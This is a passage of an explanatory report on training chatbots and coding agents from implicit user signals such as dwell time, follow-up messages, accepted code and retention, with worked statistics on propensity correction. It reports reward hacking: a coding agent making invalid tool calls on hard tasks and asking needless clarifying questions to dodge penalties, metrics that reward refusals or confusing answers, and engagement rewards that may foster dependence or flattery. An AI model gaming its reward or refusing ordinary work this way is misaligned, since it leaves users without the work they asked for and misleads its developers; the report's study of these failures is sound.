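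The ideal length of a visit also depends on the question. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) found that people with open-ended questions were most satisfied after the longest conversations, while one participant thought direct answers suited factual questions.

Idle time adds further error. Kim and colleagues measured dwell time as the gap between a click and the user's next click or query. If a chatbot's developer measured the gap between messages, an answer left on the screen during an hour's lunch would appear to have been read for an hour. The last answer in a conversation has no message after it, so the server can't record when the user stopped reading. Software on the user's device can detect when the user switches to another window, but it can't easily detect whether someone in front of a still screen is reading.

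Chatbots usually display an answer word by word as they generate it, so dwell time includes some waiting, and a developer who compared two generators by dwell time would partly be comparing their speed. The speed can also change what people think of the text. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared votes on identical answers that appeared either gradually or all at once. When an answer appeared all at once, voters were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

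### Why time per word fails too

One way to try to correct dwell time for length is to divide it by the number of words. The table shows four answers a chatbot could give to a user who asks how long to boil an egg, with invented but plausible dwell times.

| Answer | Words | Dwell time | Time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | 60 | 18 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| The same advice, padded with the history of egg cookery | 240 | 36 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
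| Confusing, so the user reads it twice | 60 | 42 seconds | 0.70 seconds |
| "I can't help with that." | 5 | 4 seconds | 0.80 seconds |

The user spends 36 seconds on the padded answer and 18 on the clear one, so raw time ranks the padded answer higher. Time per word reverses that order because the user skims the padding, but it also moves the confusing answer above the clear one and puts the refusal first. A generator trained on time per word could learn to refuse, or to write short, puzzling answers.

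The refusal wins because part of any visit has nothing to do with length. A person needs a moment to look at the text and decide what to do next. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, describe a model of search users in which this fixed part is 7.8 seconds and each word adds 0.018 seconds. For a document of $n$ words, the time per word is then

$$\frac{7.8}{n} + 0.018,$$

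which falls as $n$ rises, whatever the quality of the text. It is 0.148 seconds for 60 words and 0.051 for 240, so the shorter text scores nearly three times as high. (At 0.018 seconds per word, the simulated user is skimming, but a slower reader would show the same pattern.)

A developer could instead subtract the time that an answer of that length, topic and difficulty normally takes. This is close to what Kim and colleagues did for web pages, and it would remove the automatic advantage of short answers. Confusing answers would still have an advantage, since a reader may spend longer than expected on an answer because it is interesting or because it makes no sense.

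### The mouse-and-gaze study

Very little published work trains language models on dwell time itself, and no major developer appears to have described doing it. Meta's published work on its chatbots used hearts, thumbs and signs that a user would continue the conversation. The closest experiment, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), recorded where people looked and pointed the mouse as well as how long they stayed. It collected 1,336 tasks from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs.

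In each task, a worker chose a topic from Wikipedia and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. In 695 of the tasks, two different language models answered side by side and the worker marked the better answer. In the other 641, the worker saw one answer at a time. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which part of the text they were looking at.

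The researchers turned these records into features such as the time spent on each answer, the furthest point the worker reached and the average position in the text. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which answer the worker preferred. For comparison, they trained ordinary reward models on the text alone.

The text-only reward models correctly predicted the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not trained on these data, was correct 53% of the time. The preferences were hard to predict because the answers came from capable models and rarely contained obvious errors, and the workers were not experts on the topics. Adding data on the workers' behaviour raised accuracy to 64%.

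This figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later tested on. A random forest that used every feature reached 60.7%. With only 695 pairs, sampling error could shift the accuracy by about 3.6 points in either direction. Behaviour probably helped, but the gain over text may be closer to five points than nine.

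Workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further into. Mouse movements were generally more useful than gaze. Removing mouse movements lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 60.9%, while removing gaze lowered it to 62.7%. The mouse was most informative for long answers, because workers had to move it into the text box to scroll. They could read short answers without touching the mouse, so the random forest relied more on gaze for those.

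### Training eight models on the predictions

Chang and colleagues next tested whether better predictions would produce a better generator. They fine-tuned eight language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on the collected answers. They then trained the models to favour the answers that a scorer had predicted the workers would prefer, using a version of DPO that gives confident predictions more weight. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 new prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after this last stage. The table gives the average gain across the eight models.

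| Source of the preferences | Accuracy on the 695 pairs | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only reward model | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| The same model with behaviour added | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Random forest without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest with both | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| The workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

The random forest that used mouse data but not gaze data produced the largest gain in training, although it was not the most accurate scorer. Its gain of 0.35 was nearly three times that of the text-only reward model. The researchers suspect that noise in the gaze data harmed the generators' longer answers. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse-only forest's lead over the forest with both signals could also be partly luck.

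The workers' actual choices helped surprisingly little, given that the scorers had learned to predict them. Chang and colleagues point out that a bare choice has no confidence value, so they had to use ordinary DPO for it. A careless choice between two similar answers then counted as much as a firm preference. The lack of confidence values can't explain why the random forests beat the text-only reward model, because its predictions had them too and went through the same training.

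The average answer length fell from 228.6 to 202.5 with the mouse-only forest, although one might expect training on reading behaviour to make answers longer. The average fell almost as far, to 208.8, with the workers' actual choices, so the behaviour itself may not have caused the change. The generators also had only one round of training on existing answers, so they could not try new ways of keeping readers on the page and learn which ones worked.

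In a small check on 30 prompts, workers rated one generator's answers significantly higher after it was trained with the forest that used both signals. Training with the text-only reward model made no clear difference. The check did not include the mouse-only forest, which had produced the largest gain.

### From paid readers to a chat window

The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds asking questions and reading, so some of the recorded time may reflect the rule rather than interest. They also knew they would have to pick an answer, and some features covered the whole session, including when they marked their choice. The mouse may have been closer to the preferred answer because they had already decided. In the original sample, 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, so any conclusions about how people read are based largely on a small group.

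The side-by-side layout also helped the scorer. If a worker spends 30 seconds on one answer and 10 on the other, the worker's reading speed cancels out. An ordinary chatbot shows one answer, and 30 seconds could be long for one person and short for another. The random forest explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings of single answers on a five-point scale, partly because workers rarely changed their ratings within a session. Asking workers whether the latest answer was better than the previous one worked better, with 63% accuracy on 248 examples. Phones have no mouse, so a developer would have to use scrolling or touch instead.

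The random forest also needs a record of someone reading an answer before it can score it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that every new round of training would need new readers. The practical alternative is to use readers' behaviour to label answers they have already read, then train a reward model to predict those labels from the text alone, as Meta did with hearts. This model could score any output, but it would also learn any errors in the labels, including any tendency to count puzzled readers as interested.

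## What can be learned from what users do next?

A programmer who asks a chatbot for C++ code and gets Python may complain in the next message, delete the code, or stop using the chatbot. These implicit signals differ in how soon they arrive, how often they occur, and how much they reveal about the answer.

### Grading the next message

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on follow-up messages alone, without any comparisons. They started from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort 10,000 follow-ups by what they implied about the previous answer. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a sample the researchers read themselves, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

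Little can be learned from a change of topic, because the user may have got what they wanted or given up. Even less can be learned when the user doesn't reply. This method can't use those cases at all, so its data leaves out any answer that solves the problem and ends the conversation.

For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted the follow-ups into five grades, with instructions to choose the neutral one unless the evidence was strong.

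| Grade | Example of a follow-up | Score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral | "Okay, next question." | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Peng and colleagues then relabelled a neutral follow-up as positive if it was close in meaning to a positive one within two turns, which added about 12,000 examples. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples.

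The grades have an order, but the distance from 1 to 2 may not equal the distance from 3 to 4. The reward model therefore answers three yes-or-no questions, each with its own cross-entropy loss: is the grade above 1, above 2, above 3? The score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3),$$

where $y$ is the grade. If the three probabilities are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6, which is the average grade the network expects.

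The larger of two reward models, built from Qwen3 8B, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, beating only one of eight established reward models. It did much better on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length. It was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the other eight. Peng and colleagues attribute this lead to users who complain about long, wrong answers. But the other eight started from older models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and the test included no Qwen3 model trained on ordinary comparisons, so some of the lead may come from Qwen3 itself.

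Training on the reward model's scores also improved a generator. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote eight answers to each prompt and was then trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Its average score over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, an established reward model, scored the answers.

Including the 572 corrected refusals, only 0.3% of the data, raised the rate at which the smaller reward model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on harmless prompts, where refusing is wrong, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

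It is unclear how much of this training signal came from users. Peng and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-120b to judge satisfaction from the user's message alone, but when the message was unclear, it could label an answer it considered good as positive engagement and one it considered poor as a rejection. They don't report how many labels it assigned this way, so the reward model may partly reproduce gpt-oss-120b's preferences.

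### Corrections and long-term history

A user's complaint often explains what was wrong with an answer, and reducing the complaint to a grade loses that explanation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used the complaint to produce a better answer. If a user asked for more statistics, a language model rewrote the original answer to include them. The rewrite became the preferred output and the original the rejected one, which gave two outputs for the same prompt instead of a single graded answer.

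Their second method covers requests that drew no complaint. A language model summarises each user's past conversations, noting for example that the user likes numbers and evidence. An existing reward model uses this summary and the prompt to score 64 candidate answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both methods, and with versions of each that left out the information about the user. They then used OpenAI's o3 to compare the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers to WildChat users whose later conversations they had held out.

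| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without user history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with user history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting itself rather than from what users had said. On the WildChat test, rewriting without the follow-up gained 13.8 points, and the follow-up added another 5.7. User history added 3.4 points on the same test. On AlpacaEval 2, where the prompts come from no particular user, the follow-up and user history each added less than a point.

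The first method also relied on reward models to remove bad data. One filter discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original. Without the filters, the gain on the WildChat test shrank to about a tenth of its size. Another weakness is that Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training conversations with new ones from Llama, even though the users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers.

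Both studies found that feedback from many people is more useful than the same amount from a few. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten who had each contributed many conversations.

### How noisy are follow-ups?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations and checked whether GPT-4o-mini could do the same. The model correctly sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither 55% of the time and found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Newer models are probably better at this, since Peng and colleagues found few errors when they checked the praise and complaints that gpt-oss-120b had identified.

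Feedback can be labelled correctly and still be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a chatbot because it had complied with a harmful request. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, with and without seeing the complaint, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. With WildChat data, training on the answers written after seeing the complaint, rather than those written without it, raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

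Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such tests miss the benefit because language models judge the results. They collected 1,000 real complaints and had two models revise the answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision in 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen3-8B.

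A language model also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on the real complaints its judgements agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is firmer for answers in which the researchers had a model insert errors, because agreement there was higher (a kappa of 0.81). On those answers, feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. However, the feedback came from the model that had inserted the error, so the error was already known.

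Even a sincere and accurate complaint may apply only to the person who makes it. Someone who receives a pasta recipe and then asks for a vegan one has added a preference that could not have been predicted from the first request. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the real complaints examined by Don-Yehiya and colleagues would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A reward model trained on the rest would learn to give good answers lower scores, unless it also had information about the user.

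### Using the follow-up without a label

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on follow-ups with neither a grade nor a reward model. The developer computes the probability of each token in the original answer twice, first from the prompt $x$ alone and then with the user's follow-up $o$ added. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

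where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The chatbot answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user repeats the instruction. Suppose the first unwanted word had a probability of 40% before the complaint and 2% after it. Its signal is $\log(0.02/0.40)$, or −3.0, so training makes it less likely, while the "yes" keeps roughly the probability it had. A reward model would give the whole answer one score. This method can penalise the particular words that caused the complaint, provided the model understands the complaint.

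### Code suggestions that programmers accept

A programmer's reaction to suggested code is easier to record than a reader's opinion of an essay. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns these choices into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

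$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the reduction came almost entirely from suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

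Cursor uses users' choices directly as rewards, without a separate reward model. Its researchers considered training a second model to predict acceptance and hide weak suggestions, but they preferred to train Tab itself not to produce them. A direct reward avoids a reward model's errors, but it exists only for suggestions that someone has seen, whereas a reward model could score new ones without waiting for users. Because each training step changes the model and earlier reactions were to the old version, Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users before taking the next step. This cycle took one and a half to two hours.

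### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. If the new checkpoint passes a set of automatic tests, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours. The account mentions a reward function but no separate reward model, so Cursor also appears to use the signals directly, although it may use other models to interpret them.

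Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company does not give the original rates or the size of the test. Composer's response time also fell by 10.3%, which may itself have reduced complaints, so better edits may not account for the whole improvement.

### Two ways to escape a penalty

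Jackson and colleagues report two ways Composer learned to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which in this kind of training has about the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose an attempt at a hard task earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and 30% of attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so an invalid call, at about zero, scores better than a real attempt does on average. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

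In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask for clarification when an edit was risky, even if the request was clear. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor was monitoring the share of responses with edits and noticed when it began to fall. Cursor changed the reward function until the rate stabilised but has not published the new formula.

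Tab's training deliberately gives zero reward for making no suggestion, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts someone who is typing. But a user who has asked Composer for an edit is waiting for one. The effect on questions was also the opposite of what Nie and colleagues found in thumbs data, where reward models scored clarifying questions too low. Neither signal measures the right number of questions, which depends on the task.

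Cursor argues that live training makes cheating easier to notice, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for failures that users can see. But programmers may keep code with a security flaw they haven't found, or delete good code because their plans have changed.

GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, uses its users' behaviour mostly for testing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes training with a reward from a language model that grades each suggestion as good or bad. The team then runs A/B tests that count dismissed suggestions and the characters that users accept and keep. In one test, a new model released with changes to the editor reduced dismissals per user by 10.06%, but this was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In another, dismissals fell by 22.4% when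 the editor stopped showing suggestions that the user had already ignored, with no change to the model. Unless a developer who trains on dismissals keeps the interface constant, changes in the editor will look like changes in the quality of the code.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that training coding agents on both users' behaviour and their messages improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them.

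### Rewarding longer conversations

Developers of entertainment chatbots may look at whether users continue the conversation, since these chatbots produce no code for users to keep. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They labelled an answer as engaging if the user sent at least a certain number of further messages, and a threshold of two worked best. They used a second kind of label to mark an answer as bad if the user asked for another version of it.

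They trained small reward models built from GPT-2 on these labels. For each message, the generator, GPT-J 6B, wrote four answers, and the app showed the one with the highest score. In a 30-day test, they tried three different reward models on separate groups of new users and compared these groups with one that had no reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
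|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users of the three. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the order of the first two is not certain, but longer conversations clearly did not lead directly to more return visits. Conversations became 3% shorter when Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to every answer.

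At Meta, Nie and colleagues used predicted continuation more cautiously, as an extra score beside their thumbs model when they selected training data.

### Interest, an unsolved problem or dependence

Someone who keeps chatting with a fictional detective is probably enjoying the story, but in other products people may continue because the chatbot has failed. Suppose a user asks which form to use for a late tax return. If the answer is right, the user leaves, and the answer is labelled a failure because the conversation didn't continue. A wrong answer would be labelled engaging, because the user writes twice more to sort out the confusion.

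Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts at an earlier request, with feedback on what was missing. Some of these users were refining a useful draft, but many long conversations consisted mainly of users trying to fix inadequate answers. A generator trained to prolong conversations could learn to leave something out of every answer.

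A third possibility is dependence. A lonely person may talk to a companion chatbot every night because it helps, or because it has replaced friends they would rather see. The number of messages and visits may be the same in both cases. Chai's experiment measured conversation length, requests for new versions of a reply, and retention, none of which can distinguish the two. According to employees, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery had raised daily return visits in its A/B test. To detect dependence, a developer would need other evidence, such as surveys about users' lives or signs that people try to cut down and fail.

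### Which answer brought the user back?

Return visits are especially hard to use as a training label. A regular user may have read hundreds of answers by the thirtieth day, but the record shows only that they came back. If a developer labels all those answers as good, the reward model learns what frequent users talk about. The user may also have returned because of a new feature, a friend's recommendation or an exam the next morning.

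A randomised experiment can remove these other causes, but the effect of one answer is tiny. Suppose 30% of users normally return and a better answer to one question raises this to 30.1%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 3.3 million users in each of two groups. If a change to the whole chatbot raised the rate to 31%, about 33,000 per group would be enough. Retention can therefore help developers compare two versions of a product, but it is of little use for grading single outputs.

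The usual solution is to train on a faster signal and use retention to check the result. Chai trained on whether users continued the conversation or asked for a new version, and Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to return. The check is necessary because a signal that correlates with retention in existing data may stop doing so once a generator has learned to elicit more of it.

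### Delay, frequency and closeness to what the user wanted

Continuation and return visits are both ways of staying, but they differ so much in timing that the table lists them separately.

| Behaviour | Typical delay | How often it yields a label | Closeness to what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next message | Seconds to minutes | About 18% of follow-ups in WildChat express approval or disapproval | High when it corrects an error, low when it changes the subject |
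| Work kept or discarded | Seconds for a suggestion, up to an hour for an agent's edit | Nearly every suggestion or edit | High for visible results, low for hidden faults |
| Conversation continues | Minutes | Nearly every answer | Depends on whether the user came for company or a solution |
| User returns | Days to weeks | Once per user per period | Low for any single answer |

Frequent signals can be less useful than rare ones. Every answer can be labelled by whether the user continues the conversation, but that label may count a bad answer as good or a good answer as bad. Users explicitly correct answers much less often, but a correction can identify the exact sentence that failed.

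Whether users keep an agent's work is currently the best compromise signal for coding, but its speed advantage may shrink as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours or less, and then to judge a finished result. That judgement should be clearer than a reaction to one edit, but it covers far more decisions. Cursor says of Composer 2.5, a later version, that a single run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to find the step that earned or lost the reward.

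Retention is also hard to use as a check when training is fast. To measure it, Chai had to give each group of users the same system for 30 days. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours would release 144 in that time, and would have replaced the first long before learning whether its users had stayed.

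## Can the biases in user signals be corrected?

Some biases can be corrected if the developer knows how likely satisfied users are to leave a signal. Suppose a chatbot's factual answers satisfy 60% of users, and half of the satisfied users copy the text. Its replies to small talk satisfy 80%, but only 5% of the satisfied users copy them, because few people need a copy.

| Kind of output | Users satisfied | Satisfied users who copy | Outputs copied | Copy rate divided by propensity |
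|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Chat replies | 80% | 5% | 4% | 80% |

A reward model trained on the raw record would score factual answers far higher than chat replies, although users like the chat replies more. Dividing each copy rate by its propensity restores the order users actually prefer.

If the propensity depends only on the prompt, the answers to each prompt are in the right order even before the correction, which matters only for comparisons across prompts. The uncorrected ranking goes wrong when two answers to the same prompt have different propensities, as a warm answer and a terse one may.

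### Inverse propensity weighting

Statisticians correct for uneven propensities by giving each recorded signal a weight of one divided by its propensity. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied this to search clicks, which depend on where a result appears as well as on how relevant it is. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, adapted it to data with positive signals only. Their loss for one output is

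$$\frac{s}{t}\,\ell_1 + \left(1-\frac{s}{t}\right)\ell_0,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user left a signal and 0 if not, $t$ is the propensity, $\ell_1$ is the loss if the user was satisfied and $\ell_0$ the loss if the user wasn't.

If satisfied users have a 5% chance of copying a chat reply (the propensity), each copied reply counts as 20 satisfied users and as minus 19 dissatisfied ones. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain why a negative weight of this kind is needed in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. For every satisfied user who copies a reply, there are on average 19 more who don't, and the negative weight cancels the loss's count of those 19 as dissatisfied. If users are satisfied with 800 of 1,000 replies, they copy about 40. Those 40 count as 40 × 20 = 800 satisfied users. The other 960 replies count as 960 dissatisfied users, and subtracting 40 × 19 = 760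 leaves 200. These totals match the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

The correction makes the estimated loss noisier. Saito and colleagues showed that its variance is proportional to $p(1/t - p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the user is satisfied and $t$ is the propensity, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a signal. For the chat replies this is 0.8 × (20 − 0.8), or 15.4. If every satisfied user left a signal it would be 0.16, so the developer needs 96 times as many examples for the same precision. If 80% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages satisfied their readers, a heart rate of 0.1% would imply a propensity of 0.125%, and the developer would need about 4,000 times as many examples as if every satisfied reader left a heart.

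A common compromise is clipping, which replaces every propensity below some minimum with that minimum. This limits the largest weights but brings back some of the bias. With a minimum of 10%, each copied chat reply would count as 10 satisfied users instead of 20. The estimated satisfaction rate for chat replies would be 40%, and they would again rank below factual answers.

Saito and colleagues tested the clipped version on a music service's data, using ratings of randomly selected songs as the ground truth. It beat two older methods on almost all measures of ranking. In simulations based on film ratings, weighting always helped, but it helped less when the bias was severe, because the variance had grown too. The propensity in these tests was the chance that a user had come across an item, which the researchers estimated for songs from their popularity. A chatbot user has normally seen the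 answer, so the propensity to estimate is the chance that the user reacts to it. Most answers are new, so they have no popularity from which to estimate it.

### Why signals alone don't reveal the propensity

A product's log would contain only one column of the table above, the share of outputs copied. A copy rate of 4% is consistent with a satisfaction rate of 80% and a propensity of 5%, but also with 40% and 10%, 10% and 40%, or 4% and 100%. More data of the same kind would measure the copy rate more precisely but would not separate satisfaction from propensity.

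Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the problem "ill-defined" for this reason, noting that a propensity of 100% for every example explains the data perfectly. Anyone who trains an ordinary classifier on thumbs-ups and reads its output as satisfaction has assumed a propensity of 100%, meaning that satisfied users always give a thumbs-up.

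One solution is to assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than satisfaction does. If it depends only on whether the user asked a factual question or was chatting, for example, all chat replies have the same propensity, so ranking them by copy rate also ranks them by satisfaction. To find the satisfaction rates themselves, the developer needs a further assumption, such as that some recognisable group of chat replies satisfies everyone. If users copy 5% of the replies in that group, the propensity for chat is 5%.

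These assumptions are easiest to defend where the correction is least needed. The type of prompt plausibly affects whether users copy an answer, but a propensity that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the ranking of its answers. Tone does change the ranking, and the assumptions are harder to defend there because tone probably affects both whether an answer satisfies people and whether they react to it.

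Bekker and Davis point out that labelling a small random sample can also supply the missing quantity, the overall share of positives. A chatbot's developer could ask randomly chosen users whether a reply satisfied them. If 400 answered and 80% said yes, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, and dividing the 4% copy rate by 80% would give a propensity of 5%. The 5% is an average for all chat replies, and users who ignore the question may differ from those who answer it.

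### Seeing the same item under different conditions

Search engines can also compare clicks on the same result in different positions. If clicks on a page double when it moves from fifth place to first, the move caused the increase, since the page is the same.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when click data determine the relative relevance of all items. It represents each condition that affects clicking, such as a position on the results page, as a point in a graph, and connects two points if at least one item appeared under both conditions. The data are sufficient if and only if every point can be reached from every other along these connections. The result assumes that the chance of a click is the item's relevance multiplied by the chance that the user looks at it.

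In the worst case, every display in the dataset has a unique condition. A model can then predict the clicks perfectly without learning anything about the items, by rating them all as equally relevant and attributing every difference in clicks to the conditions. Chen and colleagues warn that describing the conditions in more detail makes such failures more likely unless the dataset also grows.

Meta's heart model, which learned to favour farewells, shows how this could happen in a chatbot. If farewells hardly ever appear before the end of a conversation, the log can't show whether users like being told goodbye or just tend to react when they are leaving.

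Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied a related click model that many companies use. One network scores relevance, another scores the effect of position, and the model adds the two scores. They proved that similar items in different positions can approximately take the place of identical ones. This would help a chatbot's developer, who rarely sees the same answer twice. They also found that a good existing ranking does no harm if the model describes users' behaviour correctly. If the model is wrong, the ranking can amplify its errors, particularly when those errors are related to where the system placed the items.

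Many developers of search systems estimate propensity and relevance together from clicks, because this requires no experiments on users. According to *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023), such methods tend to overestimate propensity, which makes the correction too weak. For the chat replies, an estimate of 10% instead of the true 5% would put satisfaction at 40%, while an estimate of 2.5% would put it at 160%, which is impossible.

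### ImplicitRM and its four hidden groups

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (ICML 2026) introduced ImplicitRM, which applies joint estimation to reward models. ImplicitRM feeds each prompt and output to a frozen language model and trains two small networks, called heads, on the final hidden state. One head predicts $p$, the chance that the user is satisfied. The other predicts $t$, the chance that the user is "active", meaning that they would copy an answer that satisfied them.

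Each user belongs to one of four groups, and only satisfied, active users copy a reply. The table gives the probabilities for a chat reply with $p$ = 80% and $t$ = 5%.

| Group | Formula | Before seeing the record | If the user did not copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and active | $pt$ | 4% | 0% |
| Dissatisfied and active | $(1-p)t$ | 1% | 1.0% |
| Satisfied and passive | $p(1-t)$ | 76% | 79.2% |
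| Dissatisfied and passive | $(1-p)(1-t)$ | 19% | 19.8% |

The last column removes the copying group and divides the remaining probabilities by $1-pt$, or 96%, so that they add up to one. (The method also adds a tiny constant to each term.) If the user doesn't copy a chat reply, there is still a 79% chance that it satisfied them, so the missing copy is weak evidence against the reply. For a factual answer with $p$ = 60% and $t$ = 50%, the same calculation gives 43%.

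The training goal is to make the observed copies as probable as possible. Since nobody observes the groups, the method maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, which averages over the groups. Let $a$ be the estimated chance that the user was satisfied, given the record, and $b$ the estimated chance that the user was active. Both are 1 if the user copied. Otherwise,

$$a = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-p)t}{1-pt}.$$

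The two heads then have ordinary cross-entropy losses with $a$ and $b$ as fractional labels:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{satisfied}} = -a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p),$$

$$\text{loss}_{\text{active}} = -b\log t - (1-b)\log(1-t).$$

Each training step computes $a$ and $b$ from the current predictions, then adjusts both heads with $a$ and $b$ held fixed. Bekker and colleagues had used weights of the same form in 2018.

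The paper proves that the satisfaction loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the possible records equals the loss a developer would compute from users' true satisfaction. In the example, $a$ is 100% for 4% of chat replies and 79.2% for the other 96%, so it averages 80%, the true rate.

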